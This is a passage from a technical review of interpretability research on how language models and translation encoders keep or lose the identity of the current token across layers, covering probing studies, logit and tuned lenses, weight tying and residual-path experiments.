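| 40% mask symbols, 5% unchanged | Yes | No | Yes |
| 35% mask symbols, 5% random | No | Yes | No |
| 40% selected, split 80/10/10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four models lose information about the token at first, but only the two that make predictions at unchanged tokens recover it. The model trained only on mask symbols does not recover it, as predicted.

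In the model trained with unchanged tokens but no random ones, a visible token at a scored position was always correct, so the model never had to check it against the context. Its information about the token still falls and then rises, so uncertainty about whether the visible token is correct can't be the general cause of the pattern. It seems more likely that the token becomes less distinct as the states take in context, and that it returns because the loss rewards recovering it. Random tokens have a separate effect, since the model trained with them but without unchanged tokens lost information about the token faster.

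This comparison is better evidence about the training objective than the 2019 contrast between a masked model and a translation encoder, because the four models share an architecture and attention pattern, and their recipes differ in only a small share of the tokens. However, Wettig and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training with several random seeds, and the estimate still measures how states cluster.

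### How much is missing in the middle

A token's identity can become less distinct in clusters of hidden states and still be easy to recover from them. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied BERT's output layer, which had only received states from the top of the network, to the states of every other layer. They used inputs without mask symbols. At most intermediate layers of most models, the output layer predicted the correct token more than 80% of the time.

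The errors can look like plausible substitutions. For a film review that begins "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix", the reading from layers 6 and 7 begins "it was was a bittersweet". The apostrophe and the "s" both became "was", while the longer words stayed intact.

Kao and colleagues trained no new classifier, so the high scores can't come from a probe that learned the task itself. The lower scores for BERT-large are harder to interpret, because the model may have lost more of the token in its middle layers or may store it there in a form that its output layer can't decode. A projection trained for each layer, which a later section covers, can help distinguish these cases.

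*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) gives similar evidence. It compares how much of a token's new state comes from its own position with how much comes from other positions, counting both attention and the residual connection. In BERT and its successor RoBERTa, more comes from the token's own position. The paper links this to the training task, in which most visible tokens fit their context and the model only needs to reproduce them.

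### States at masked positions

Every mask symbol starts from the same embedding and differs only in position, so all information about the hidden word has to come from the context.

*exBERT* (2019), which presents a tool for inspecting BERT, follows one masked word, "escape", through the layers. At layer 1, the masked token's state most resembles those of punctuation marks and determiners such as "the", and the token attends most strongly to itself. Signs of a verb appear at layer 5 and become clear at layer 6. At the end, the model predicts verbs such as "pass", "see" and "breathe", which are the right part of speech but not the masked word.

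Some predictions form much earlier. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) fits a linear map from each layer of BERT to the final layer, then reads a prediction from the mapped state. From layer 3 onwards, the top prediction matches the model's final prediction, right or wrong, in more than 25% of cases.

*Mask More and Mask Later* (Liao, Thulke and colleagues, 2022) applied the 2019 estimate to masked positions in a 24-layer model. Most of the information about the hidden token appears within the first few layers, and the rest accumulates gradually. Wettig and colleagues trained models of the same depth with a very similar recipe. In those models, visible tokens become less distinct at first and recover, if at all, in the last few layers. So the lower layers add token information at masked positions, while the states at visible positions become less specific to their own token.

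Liao and colleagues also built models that leave mask symbols out of the main network and add them only in two small final layers. After the first of these layers, the estimate is about as high as at the top of the ordinary model, so one layer can apparently do most of the rebuilding once the states of the visible words contain enough context. But the ordinary model predicts hidden words better, with a perplexity of 7.8 compared with 9.5 and 9.3 for the two new designs (lower is better). The estimate, which covers only the 1,000 most frequent tokens, evidently misses part of what matters for prediction.

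Masked and visible positions also differ in how their states use the available dimensions. In *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) ran 5 million tokens of text through RoBERTa, once with 15% of the tokens masked and once without masks. They counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variation among the states. This number was higher for the masked text in almost every layer, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. The states at masked positions also spread over more directions with depth.

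Meng and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this spread. The final masked states need many independent directions to produce suitable probabilities for thousands of words in many different contexts. At the input, these states span few directions because they consist of one shared vector plus a position embedding. The paper then argues that attention alone can't produce the increase if the masked states stay within the space that visible tokens use. The proof leaves out the feed-forward steps and the residual connections, so the RoBERTa measurements are stronger evidence about real models. These measurements concern the size of the space, though, and a token's identity could still depend on a direction with little variation, which a 90% threshold would ignore.

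Some properties are nevertheless encoded in the same way at masked and visible positions. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) trained a linear probe on visible tokens to tell which object a token belonged to, then applied it to masked tokens. The probe transferred better in deeper layers and reached perfect accuracy in some of them. This is compatible with the RoBERTa result, because masked states can share the directions that encode one property with visible states and still use additional directions.

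### Whether rebuilding helps on other tasks

Voita and colleagues suggested that masked models adapt well to new tasks partly because their final states represent the current token. The recipe experiments give this idea little support. After fine-tuning, the model that Wettig and colleagues trained only on mask symbols scored 84.5 on MNLI, compared with 84.3 for the 80/10/10 model. On QNLI, a test of whether a passage answers a question, the scores were 91.6 and 91.2. The 80/10/10 model scored higher only at judging the sentiment of film reviews, by 93.0 to 92.8. A model that doesn't rebuild its tokens in pretraining can evidently do just as well on tasks about whole sentences, at least when fine-tuning can change its weights.

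Frozen states give a fairer test of what pretraining left in the top layers. Devlin and colleagues used the last four layers of BERT, without fine-tuning, to find the names of people, places and organizations. The 80/10/10 recipe scored 94.9 and the recipe with only mask symbols scored 94.0. A recipe with 80% mask symbols, 20% random tokens and no unchanged ones scored 94.6, even though the results of Wettig and colleagues suggest that such a model wouldn't rebuild its tokens either. Much of the gap between the 80/10/10 and mask-only recipes may therefore come from the mask-only model never having made predictions at positions that show ordinary words, rather than from its not rebuilding the token.

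Leaving some selected tokens unchanged mattered more in the design that keeps mask symbols out of the main network. Liao and colleagues tested a version of this design with ordinary self-attention in its final layers. It averaged 88.2 on three tasks when all selected tokens were masked, 89.0 when 20% of them were left unchanged, and 87.9 when that 20% was replaced with random tokens instead. The benefit of scoring visible tokens seems to depend on the architecture.

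Meng and colleagues improved their model without relying on unchanged tokens. They kept mask symbols out of the encoder and used a small decoder to make the predictions, then discarded the decoder before fine-tuning. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, rose from 85.2 to 86.1. Adding the same decoder while leaving the mask symbols in the encoder gave 85.1, so the extra layers don't explain the gain.

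### Newer encoders

The experiment by Wettig and colleagues also replicates the 2019 result, since their 80/10/10 model has four times as many layers and still rebuilds its tokens near the top. But they recommended training on mask symbols alone, and some newer encoders do so. *NeoBERT* (2025) replaced the 80/10/10 split on 15% of tokens with mask symbols only, on 20% of tokens. If the earlier result on mask-only training carries over, NeoBERT should not rebuild visible tokens, even though it is still a masked language model.

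Broader surveys don't settle the question. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed 25 models, including encoders, and found that word identity is prominent in early layers and harder for a linear classifier to read in deeper ones. This trend combines several architectures and training recipes. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear probes on large language models and found that word identity became harder to read towards the middle layers, partly recovered, then declined again near the output. In the 2019 masked model, by contrast, the recovery continued to the top layer, where the model makes its prediction.

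## Left-to-right models: from the current token to the next

In a left-to-right model, the state at "the" in "Thanks for all the" has to become a prediction of "fish". But the residual stream also carries the embedding of "the" upwards, and computations at later positions may still depend on the identity of that word. A masked model has an easier task on unmasked text, because the input token at each position is also the correct output.

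### What the loss rewards at one position

Training adjusts the weights along the gradient, which gives the direction of change that lowers the loss fastest. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, pick one state, at a given layer and position, and split the gradient into three parts:

∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared)

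The direct part comes from the next-token prediction at the same position. The pre-cached part comes from predictions at later positions, which depend on this state through attention. The shared part comes from paths that bypass the state, but it still affects the state because a layer uses the same weights at every position.

A toy task shows why the pre-cached part matters. Each sequence opens with random tokens and continues with tokens that most often followed "A" in the opening. A two-layer model can solve this if its first layer marks every position right after an "A" and its second layer reads which tokens are at those positions. During the opening, the mark doesn't help predict the next token, which is random. When Rofin and colleagues blocked all gradients from later positions, the models couldn't learn the task. Because the next-token loss is summed over the whole sequence, training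 can lead a state to keep information that its own prediction doesn't need, including the identity of the token at its position.

This reward may not extend to the upper layers. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) describes an experiment that freezes the states of all earlier tokens at some layer, so that the layers above keep reading the frozen version. In some cases, freezing up to half of the layers caused no loss of performance. In those cases, later positions need only what the lower layers recorded about a token, so the upper layers can use its position to predict the next token.

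### Past and future in the 2019 models

Voita and colleagues measured information about both the current and the next token in their six-layer left-to-right model. For the next token, they repeated the clustering estimate, using only occurrences where both tokens were among the 1,000 most frequent subwords. Information about the next token rises with depth as information about the current token falls.

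Towards the top layers, the most similar states also become less likely to share the same left neighbour and more likely to share the same right neighbour, which the model hasn't read yet. The states lose more information about a word's position in its sentence than those in the translation encoder do.

A third test uses grammar. Combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) gives each word a label, called a supertag, for what the word combines with on each side. In "The cat chased the mouse", the verb "chased" has the supertag (S\NP)/NP. The "/NP" means that the verb first takes a noun phrase on its right, and the "\NP" means that it then takes one on its left to form a sentence, S. The supertag therefore has one part about earlier words and one part about later words.

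In the left-to-right model, similar states at first agree increasingly on the left part. In higher layers, this agreement declines while agreement on the right part grows. The model apparently encodes the structure of the text so far, then uses the same space to predict what follows. This helps explain why the states don't shift directly from representing the current token to representing the next one, since they are organized by context in between.

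Like the clustering estimate, these tests compare whole states and can miss a property that is still readable along some direction. The two information curves also overlap in what they measure. "Barack" makes "Obama" likely, so a state that held only the current token would also carry information about the next one.

### The logit lens

A more direct way to follow the change is to ask which token a state would predict if the network stopped there. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, does this by applying the model's final normalization and output matrix to an intermediate state. (Logits are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities.) Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain it through the residual stream. If hₗ is the state after layer l and Fₖ is what a later layer k adds, the model's real scores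 are

LayerNorm(hₗ + Σₖ Fₖ) · W

where W is the output matrix. The logit lens leaves out the sum, as if the remaining layers added nothing. Kao and colleagues read BERT in much the same way, but for a visible token in BERT the input and the correct output coincide. In a left-to-right model they differ, so the reading can show which of the two a state resembles.

In the first results, on GPT-2, the readings converged fairly steadily on the model's final answer, and the input token dropped out of the top guesses right after the first layer. But Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M the top guess is often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favours some vocabulary items over others, and its average output differs from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers.

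"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" attributes part of the logit lens's problems to drift, meaning that different layers represent the same feature in different ways. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a matrix A and an offset b for each layer and applying the logit lens to Ah + b, where h is the layer's hidden state. A and b are trained to make the result match the model's final distribution as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicts the final output much better than the logit lens does, but that output is a prediction of the next token. It isn't designed to show whether the hidden state still contains the identity of the current token.

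### Where the switch occurs

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, used the logit lens to look for both the current token and the next. They suspected that residual connections carry the current token into layers where it interferes with the prediction, an effect they call input-output leakage. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, whose input and output embeddings are tied (they share one matrix), so the matrix row nearest a state can belong to either token.

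These are the readings at three positions in a Wikipedia article on the Fourier transform:

| Layers | At "musical" | At "chord" | At "intensities" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | musical | chord | intensities, myself |
| 7–9 | musical | chord | itself |
| 10 | musical | chords | itself |
| 11–17 | musical | itself | itself |
| 18–20 | musical | into | itself, of |
| 21–26 | instrument | into | of |
| Actual next token | chord | into | of |

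The layer at which the input token fades varies a lot. "Intensities" fades after layer 6, while "musical" remains the top reading up to layer 20 and is then replaced by a plausible but wrong prediction. Many middle layers decode to neither the current token nor the next. The word "itself" appears at several unrelated positions, which may reflect the lens's bias towards certain words more than anything the model has computed.

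Lys and colleagues measured this on 1,000 sequences from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each layer, they counted how often the current token and the actual next token were among the five best matches. At around layer 17 of 26, the next token began to appear among them more often than the current one.

They also used two measures without a cut-off. One is the cosine similarity between a state and each token's embedding, which depends on the angle between them. The other projects the state h onto the line from the input token's embedding e₁ to the output token's embedding e₂, scaled so that the input token gives 0 and the output token gives 1:

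p = (h − e₁) · (e₂ − e₁) / ‖e₂ − e₁‖²

Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B show the same kind of transition, at different depths.

This shows that the states of these models come to resemble the next token in late layers, but not that they lose the current token. Suppose e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, and the state is a·e₁ + b·e₂ plus other content perpendicular to both. The formula reduces to p = (b − a + 1)/2. With a = 3 and b = 2, p is 0. If later layers add 2 units of the output token, b becomes 4 and p becomes 1. The measure has moved all the way from input to output, although the input token's component is still 3. It also gives the same score, 0.5, to a state with one unit of each token and a state with neither.

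The cosine curves separate these last two cases better, but a cosine also falls when anything else in the state grows, even if the input token's component stays the same.

### One matrix for two jobs

Tying the embeddings creates a conflict that next-token prediction alone does not. If the state at "Barack" is exactly the row for "Barack", the score for any token is the dot product of that row with the token's own row. When all rows have the same length, "Barack" itself scores highest, so a tied model with no layers would tend to predict that the current token repeats. It would also give "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", since the dot product is the same in either order. The layers have to overcome both problems. With separate matrices, the input row for "Barack" can point in the same direction as the output row for "Obama".

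The shared matrix resembles an output matrix more than an input matrix. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, trained on different releases of the same dataset. After fitting the best linear map between each pair of matrices, they found that the rows of the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 to those of the untied output matrix and 0.525 to those of the untied input matrix. They trace this bias to early training, when the gradients reaching the shared matrix from the output end are much larger than those from the input end. Scaling up the input gradients reduced the bias.

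So when a state in Gemma matches the row for its current token, it matches a vector that training has probably shaped mostly for output. Tuned lens results suggest that tying hurts the first layers. At the input of OLMo-1B, the lens's best reading was about 9.2 bits from the model's final distribution in the tied version and 7.0 bits in the untied one. Some of the apparent competition between the current and the next token may therefore come from tying.

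Many larger models avoid this by using separate matrices for input and output embeddings. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the Qwen3 family ties its embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion, and OLMo 2 and 3 untie them at every size. When the embeddings are untied, similarity results depend on which matrix is used. Mistral has two matrices, and Lys and colleagues don't say which one they used for its similarity curves.

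### Both tokens in one state

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) present *InTraVisTo*, a tool that displays a token for every hidden state of a model. For models with separate input and output matrices, they found that early layers make more sense when read with the input matrix and late layers with the output matrix. By default, the tool blends the two in proportion to depth, so a state a quarter of the way up is read with three quarters of the input matrix and one quarter of the output matrix.

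Brunello and colleagues also decoded each state with both matrices separately. While building the tool, they observed that the embeddings of the input and output tokens often coexist in the same state through all the layers, and that the output token often has high probability from the first layers. They give no counts, but the observation fits the arithmetic above, since a vector with thousands of dimensions has room for both tokens. A reading that shows only the best match will display one at a time.

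In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After the first layer, the tuned lens already predicts the model's final output token 28% to 33% of the time, while the logit lens does so about 1% of the time in the early layers.

They then looked at which directions of the state each lens relies on most, and compared these directions between neighbouring layers. The overlap rises, stays nearly level and falls again, which they use to divide the network into three phases:

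| Phase | Average share of depth | What happens, in their interpretation | Logit lens finds the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19.8% | The layers add several candidate tokens | about 1% |
| Second | 59.0% | One candidate rises above the others | 3–10% |
| Third | 21.2% | The layers write the winner where the output matrix can read it | 30–50% |

In the second phase, the learned lens reaches about 56%, so the prediction forms long before it can be decoded with the output matrix. The late switch in Gemma may likewise mark the point where the next token can be decoded with the shared matrix, well after much of the information has arrived. The second phase is longer in deeper models, while the other two phases take up roughly the same number of layers whatever the model's depth.

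However, the high scores after the first layer have a simpler explanation than a set of candidates. If the state still contains the current token, a trained lens can learn that "Obama" follows "Barack" and supply the prediction itself. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the phases is correlational. Training the same lens on the input embeddings alone would be a useful control, showing how much of the 28% to 33% it can reach.

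Their measurements also suggest one way the current token could fade. Each layer's addition is nearly perpendicular to the existing state throughout the network, and in the last phase the additions grow by up to ten times. Additions of that size can outweigh the original embedding without cancelling any of it. The measurements don't rule out cancellation, because the embedding may by then be such a small part of the state that removing it would hardly change the angle between the addition and the state.

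### Weakening the residual path

If the residual path carries the current token further than the prediction needs, weakening it should help. Lys and colleagues tested this by multiplying the incoming state by a number α before adding a layer's output:

xₗ₊₁ = α xₗ + Fₗ(LN(xₗ))

An ordinary transformer has α = 1. Setting α to 0 removes the direct path, but this made training worse, so the experiments only weakened the path. The models were GPT-2-style transformers with 12 layers and 150 million parameters, and were trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text.

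First they weakened the path at one layer at a time, trying all twelve. Weakening it at the first layer gave the best validation loss, and the last layer came second. In another version, the model learned during training where to weaken the path, starting from equal weights on all layers. It settled on the last layer and did better than a model with a fixed cut there from the start. The final comparison covers four text collections:

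| Version | Wikitext | LAMBADA | OpenWebText | Fineweb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 28.46 | 32.99 | 34.74 | 38.87 |
| Fixed cut | 28.62 | 33.38 | 34.84 | 38.98 |
| Learned | 28.75 | 33.52 | 35.50 | 39.19 |

The paper doesn't name the metric in this comparison, but the text refers to accuracy, so higher is better. The learned version's gains are small, between 0.29 and 0.76 points, and Lys and colleagues report no repeated runs. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) gives a rough idea of the noise. Oskin trained nine 12-layer models with 125 million parameters that differed only in their random seed. Among the five that trained successfully, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, ranged from 25.4% to 27.1%. That spread is about three times the LAMBADA gain in the residual experiment, although the training text differed.

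The location of the gains is also awkward for the leakage account. In Gemma, the switch comes about two thirds of the way up, which would correspond to layer 8 of 12. The best places to weaken the path were the two ends. (The paper's conclusion says that fixed cuts can help when applied late in the network, which doesn't fit well with the first layer doing best.)

It helps to write out what a cut at layer m does to the final state:

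α (x₀ + outputs of the layers before m) + outputs of layer m and above

A cut at the first layer shrinks only x₀, the embedding, so it is the cleanest test of whether the current token is too strong, and it did help. But in a model with tied input and output embeddings, the length of the embeddings also affects the size of the output scores, so the model can't freely shorten them at the input. GPT-2 ties its embeddings. If these models do too, a cut at the first layer may help by letting the input and output use different scales. A cut at the last layer shrinks the embedding together with everything the first eleven layers have computed, including most of the prediction, so an improvement there is very weak evidence about the current token in particular.

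### Does the objective push the token out?

Oskin replies to Lys and colleagues and disputes that the middle layers are misaligned. In his models, what attention adds to the stream is nearly perpendicular to the final prediction at every depth, as measured through the output matrix. He argues that this protects the prediction, because attention averages vectors from many positions, and if those vectors already pointed at particular next tokens, averaging would mix the predictions together.

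To test this, he rotated the attention value vectors in trained models by 10° towards the output directions. This raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated value, without averaging, the ratio fell to 1.05. The middle states that decode to neither the current token nor the next may therefore support useful computation in directions that the output matrix ignores.

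Forcing every layer to agree with the final prediction didn't improve the models. A penalty on the difference between each layer's predicted distribution and the final one lowered LAMBADA accuracy from 27.1% to 14.2% at its strongest setting. A penalty on the angle alone kept the scores of the successful runs close to normal, but reduced the effective dimensions of the lower layers' states from 25 to about 14.

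Oskin also divided the score of the final answer among everything that had been added to the stream. The last few feed-forward steps supply almost all of it, and the token embedding supplies essentially none. This result doesn't rule out leakage, because a leftover embedding would mainly raise the score of the current token, which the calculation doesn't cover.

*TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to weakening the residual path and supplies the current token again at every layer. The models have extra embedding tables, and each layer adds a mixture of the current token's entries to the residual stream. Each layer learns how much of the mixture to add and can reduce it almost to zero. At sizes from 350 million to 1 billion parameters, these models predicted text better than ordinary ones. At 1 billion parameters, predictions improved in every band of token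 frequency, from the rarest to the most common.

The experiment shows that deeper layers can benefit from an added input that depends on the current token. One would expect little benefit if the token were only a nuisance there. But the experiment doesn't show that these layers need to know which token it is, because the extra tables also add parameters and their entries don't have to encode identity. The entry for "Barack" could simply make the model more likely to predict "Obama".

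Jaiswal and colleagues motivate their design by reporting that an ordinary model loses token identity. They used template sentences that differed in a single word, such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", and measured the distance between the hidden states for the two words. This distance stayed near zero through most layers and grew only in the last few. They conclude that the model can't recover the token's identity once the middle layers have erased the distinction. But the late growth suggests that the middle layers hadn't erased it. A left-to-right model gets context only from preceding words, and those were identical, so the growth must come from a small difference that remained. Raw distances are also hard to compare across layers when the states themselves grow in magnitude.

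Next-token prediction determines what must be readable at the final layer, but it doesn't require the model to delete the current token's identity. The loss depends on the differences between scores, so the current token only has to score well below the likely next ones. A gap of 7 makes one token about 1,100 times as likely as another, whether the lower score is 20 or −20. The layers can create that gap by raising the next token's score and leaving the current token's score unchanged. In a model with untied embeddings, information about the current token can even remain in directions that barely affect the output.

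The residual experiments are compatible with this weaker view. At most, they suggest that the standard architecture gives the embedding somewhat more weight than the prediction needs. Attributing the gain to the mismatch between current and next token would require weakening the same residual path in a masked model, where the visible token is nearly always the right answer. If the masked model improved just as much, next-token prediction would not explain the gain.

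## Translation encoders: keeping the source word

A translation encoder is trained only to produce final states that help the decoder, which has to use them to find and translate every word of the source sentence.

### What the decoder needs

To write "poisson" when translating "Thanks for all the fish" into French, the decoder needs a key at "fish" that matches its query and a value there that identifies the word. Both come from the same final encoder state, so that state has to help the decoder find the word and translate it. Position and grammatical role help the decoder find it. Translating it depends mostly on the word's identity, but also on some context, because French uses a different word for the verb "to fish". The decoder needs different source words at different steps, so the encoder has to keep all of them available.

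Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019), in *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification*, tested how far the decoder gets with words and positions alone. They removed the encoder and trained a decoder that attends directly to the sum of the word and position embeddings. These are their results for Finnish to English, in BLEU, which scores the overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100:

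| Source states | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Word embeddings only | 7.1 |
| Word and position embeddings | 15.9 |
| After a 1-layer encoder | 17.6 |
| After a 3-layer encoder | 18.4 |
| After a 6-layer encoder | 18.9 |

A model without an encoder, whose decoder sees only the source words and their positions, gets most of the full model's score, and adding one encoder layer closes more than half of the remaining gap. From German to English, the model without an encoder scored 29.5, compared with 32.6 for the full model. Its decoder partly makes up for the missing encoder by spreading its attention over more source words. Still, an encoder that added context while leaving each word and its position readable would be enough for the decoder.

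### What the 2019 study found

The translation encoder in the 2019 experiment fits this description fairly well. It loses token identity gradually, and its states change steadily less from one layer to the next. Voita and colleagues conclude that context refines the states while most of the information about the word remains.

They also tested whether the states preserve word position. For each state, they found the five most similar states of the same word and measured how much the words' positions in their sentences differed. Position matters less with depth in all three models, but the decline is smallest in the translation encoder. When they plotted occurrences of "it", the translation encoder's states were still visibly ordered by position in the last layer. The masked model also attends in both directions, so the attention pattern can't explain why it loses more position information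 than the translation encoder. A plausible reason is that the translation decoder has to find words in the source sentence.

The translation encoder's mixing of "is", "are", "was" and "were" fits less well, because German distinguishes all four, so the decoder needs to distinguish them too. Since the model translates well, its states probably still encode the difference in a form that a two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

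### Reading the source word from the top layer

Liu, Niehues and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Zero-Shot Translation by Disentangling Positional Information*, trained linear classifiers on the final encoder states of multilingual translation models to predict the token at each position and, separately, the position itself. They then trained versions of the models without the residual connection around the attention step in one middle layer. In that layer, information about a token can stay at its own position only if attention puts weight on it.

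| Training data | Model | Token accuracy | Position accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT (4 languages) | Standard | 99.9% | 93.3% | 29.8 |
| | Modified | 48.5% | 51.4% | 29.4 |
| Europarl (9 languages) | Standard | 99.5% | 85.1% | 35.6 |
| | Modified | 71.6% | 22.5% | 35.4 |
| PMIndia (10 languages) | Standard | 99.6% | 90.1% | 30.4 |
| | Modified | 63.3% | 26.9% | 29.9 |

In the standard encoders, the token remains almost perfectly readable up to the top layer. This is consistent with the falling curve from 2019, which reflects only how the states cluster. The result doesn't show that translation preserves tokens better than other objectives, because Liu and colleagues trained no language models for comparison.

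The modified models show that the translation objective doesn't require each word to stay at its own position. Token accuracy drops by 28 to 51 points, while BLEU for the language pairs seen in training falls by only 0.2 to 0.5. The decoder must still be getting the source words, probably from states at other positions or in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. In the standard design, the residual connections keep the words in place, and the objective doesn't favor moving them.

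Moving them can improve translation between language pairs the model never saw in training. The researchers removed the connection to make encoder states depend less on the source language's word order. On Europarl, this raised BLEU for such pairs from 8.2 to 26.7, but removing the connection in more layers made training much harder.

### Earlier results from recurrent networks

The two 2018 studies that Voita and colleagues wanted to explain both used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time and carry a state forward.

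In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained two-layer networks on several tasks with the same text. They found that untrained networks did surprisingly well at part-of-speech tagging when the probe had plenty of training data. They suspected that the probe was memorizing combinations of neighbouring words, so they trained classifiers to identify those neighbours. For example, a classifier might have to identify "Thanks" from the state at "all" in "Thanks for all the fish". Untrained networks did better at this than every trained network.

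Voita and colleagues explain that nothing forces an untrained network to discard information about its input. But the test measured how well a state preserves neighbouring words, not the word at its own position. The result supports the idea that training discards input detail, but is weak evidence that training makes a network lose the current token.

Zhang and Bowman's appendix contains a comparison that bears more directly on translation encoders. They trained some models with attention, so that the decoder could read the state at every source word, and others without it. These are the part-of-speech accuracies from the top encoder layer after training on 5 million sentences:

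| Training task | With attention | Without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the sentence | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| Reproducing the same sentence | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Predicting a neighbouring sentence | 76.4% | 86.1% |

Always choosing a word's most common tag gives 89.9%, so a score far below that suggests the probe can't reliably recover even the word itself. Attention raises the probe's score when the output depends on the input word by word, and lowers it when the output is a different sentence. The direction of these effects is the same at every amount of training data tested. Word-level information seems to stay in the top layer when both the decoder can read each state and the task depends on each word. But the translation model with attention is also a much better translator, which may explain part of its lead.

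The other study, Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, asked which phrases a word belongs to. In "The cat chased the mouse", the smallest phrase around "mouse" is a noun phrase, the next is a verb phrase, and the one after that is the whole sentence. Probes had to name the type of phrase at each level. For the second level, accuracy changed as follows over the four layers:

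| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 62.5% | 78.6% | 76.1% | 71.9% |
| Translation encoder | 70.7% | 73.1% | 75.7% | 77.8% |

Blevins and colleagues suggest that the upper layers of the language model replace grammatical information with information about word probabilities. Voita and colleagues see the same contrast in their results, since a translation encoder takes in context but never has to switch to predicting a label.

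The contrast doesn't hold for every kind of grammatical information. In the translation encoder, accuracy for the smallest phrase stops improving after the third layer. Accuracy at detecting whether two words are directly linked in the sentence's grammar falls from 73% in the first layer to 63% in the rest. The two models also differ in training text, size and architecture.

### Has the encoder already translated the word?

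An encoder could also help the decoder by turning each source word into something close to its translation. *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers* (Xu, van Genabith and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the target words can be read from encoder states.

They froze a trained six-layer model and learned a linear projection from each encoder layer to the decoder's output classifier. Source and target sentences differ in length and word order, so they also had to line the words up. For this, they combined the attention weights of all 48 decoder heads into one matrix A, using learned proportions, and computed

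T = AᵀE

where E holds the encoder states, one per row. Each row of T is a weighted mixture of source states for one target position, and the probe has to name the target word from it. In a further test, they translated without attention, by feeding each projected source state directly to the classifier. The last column gives the single-word BLEU for this test, which ignores word order.

| Encoder layer | English–German accuracy | Czech–English accuracy | Single-word BLEU, English–German |
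|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 40.7% | 41.9% | 33.1 |
| 2 | 43.8% | 45.3% | 41.0 |
| 4 | 47.1% | 47.9% | 46.8 |
| 6 | 49.2% | 49.4% | 48.6 |

The complete English–German model reaches a single-word BLEU of 62.0. The encoder therefore makes target words easier to read from its representations, and Xu and colleagues conclude that translation happens progressively across the encoder's layers.

Most of the accuracy is already present at the embeddings, though, before any layer has run. A probe that recognizes "fish" can learn that "Fisch" is the likely translation, much as a tuned lens can learn that "Obama" follows "Barack". But with a randomly initialized encoder, the probe reached only 23.7%, both at the embeddings and at the top layer. Training must therefore have arranged the embeddings so that a linear map takes many words close to their translations. This model uses one matrix for the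 source embeddings, the target embeddings and the output classifier, which may help. The six layers add another 8.5 points, presumably because context helps to choose between possible translations.

Synonyms can help show whether an encoder keeps a source word or replaces it with its translation. "Big" and "large" can both become "groß" in German, so an encoder that kept only the translation could merge them. Liu and colleagues found near-perfect token accuracy, which suggests that standard encoders keep such differences, although their study used other models and languages. The encoder's states seem to become easier to translate without losing the source word.

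The encoder and decoder can also divide the work differently. Xu and colleagues trained a model with ten encoder layers and two decoder layers, which translated slightly better than the model with six of each (28.5 BLEU, compared with 28.0) and more than twice as fast. But the probe's accuracy at the top of the encoder was 50.4%, only about one point higher than in the six-and-six model, so the encoder didn't get much closer to finished translations even with a much shallower decoder.

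### Newer encoder-decoder models

Few newer studies measure token identity in translation encoders. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, notes that encoder-decoder models are harder to analyse because of the attention between the encoder and decoder. The closest recent studies examine how the hidden states of multilingual models change between languages.

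Qu, Ding and Watanabe (2024), in *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder*, studied models in which a tag at the start of the source sentence names the target language. They gave the encoder a German sentence and its English counterpart, both tagged for English, and compared the resulting states. The two sets of states became more similar from layer to layer, and near the top the target language influenced them more than the source language did. Encoders with six, eight and ten layers all showed this. The comparison averages the states over each sentence, so it shows a change of language but not what happens to each word.

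The source words can survive this change, at least when the target language is the same as the source. Qu and colleagues asked the models to translate sentences into their own language, which they had never done in training. English-to-English translation scored 73.5 BLEU, compared with 44.0 for German to English. The models reproduced short sentences perfectly and changed only a few words in long ones. The English tag also affects the encoder, so an English sentence tagged for German may not keep its words as well.

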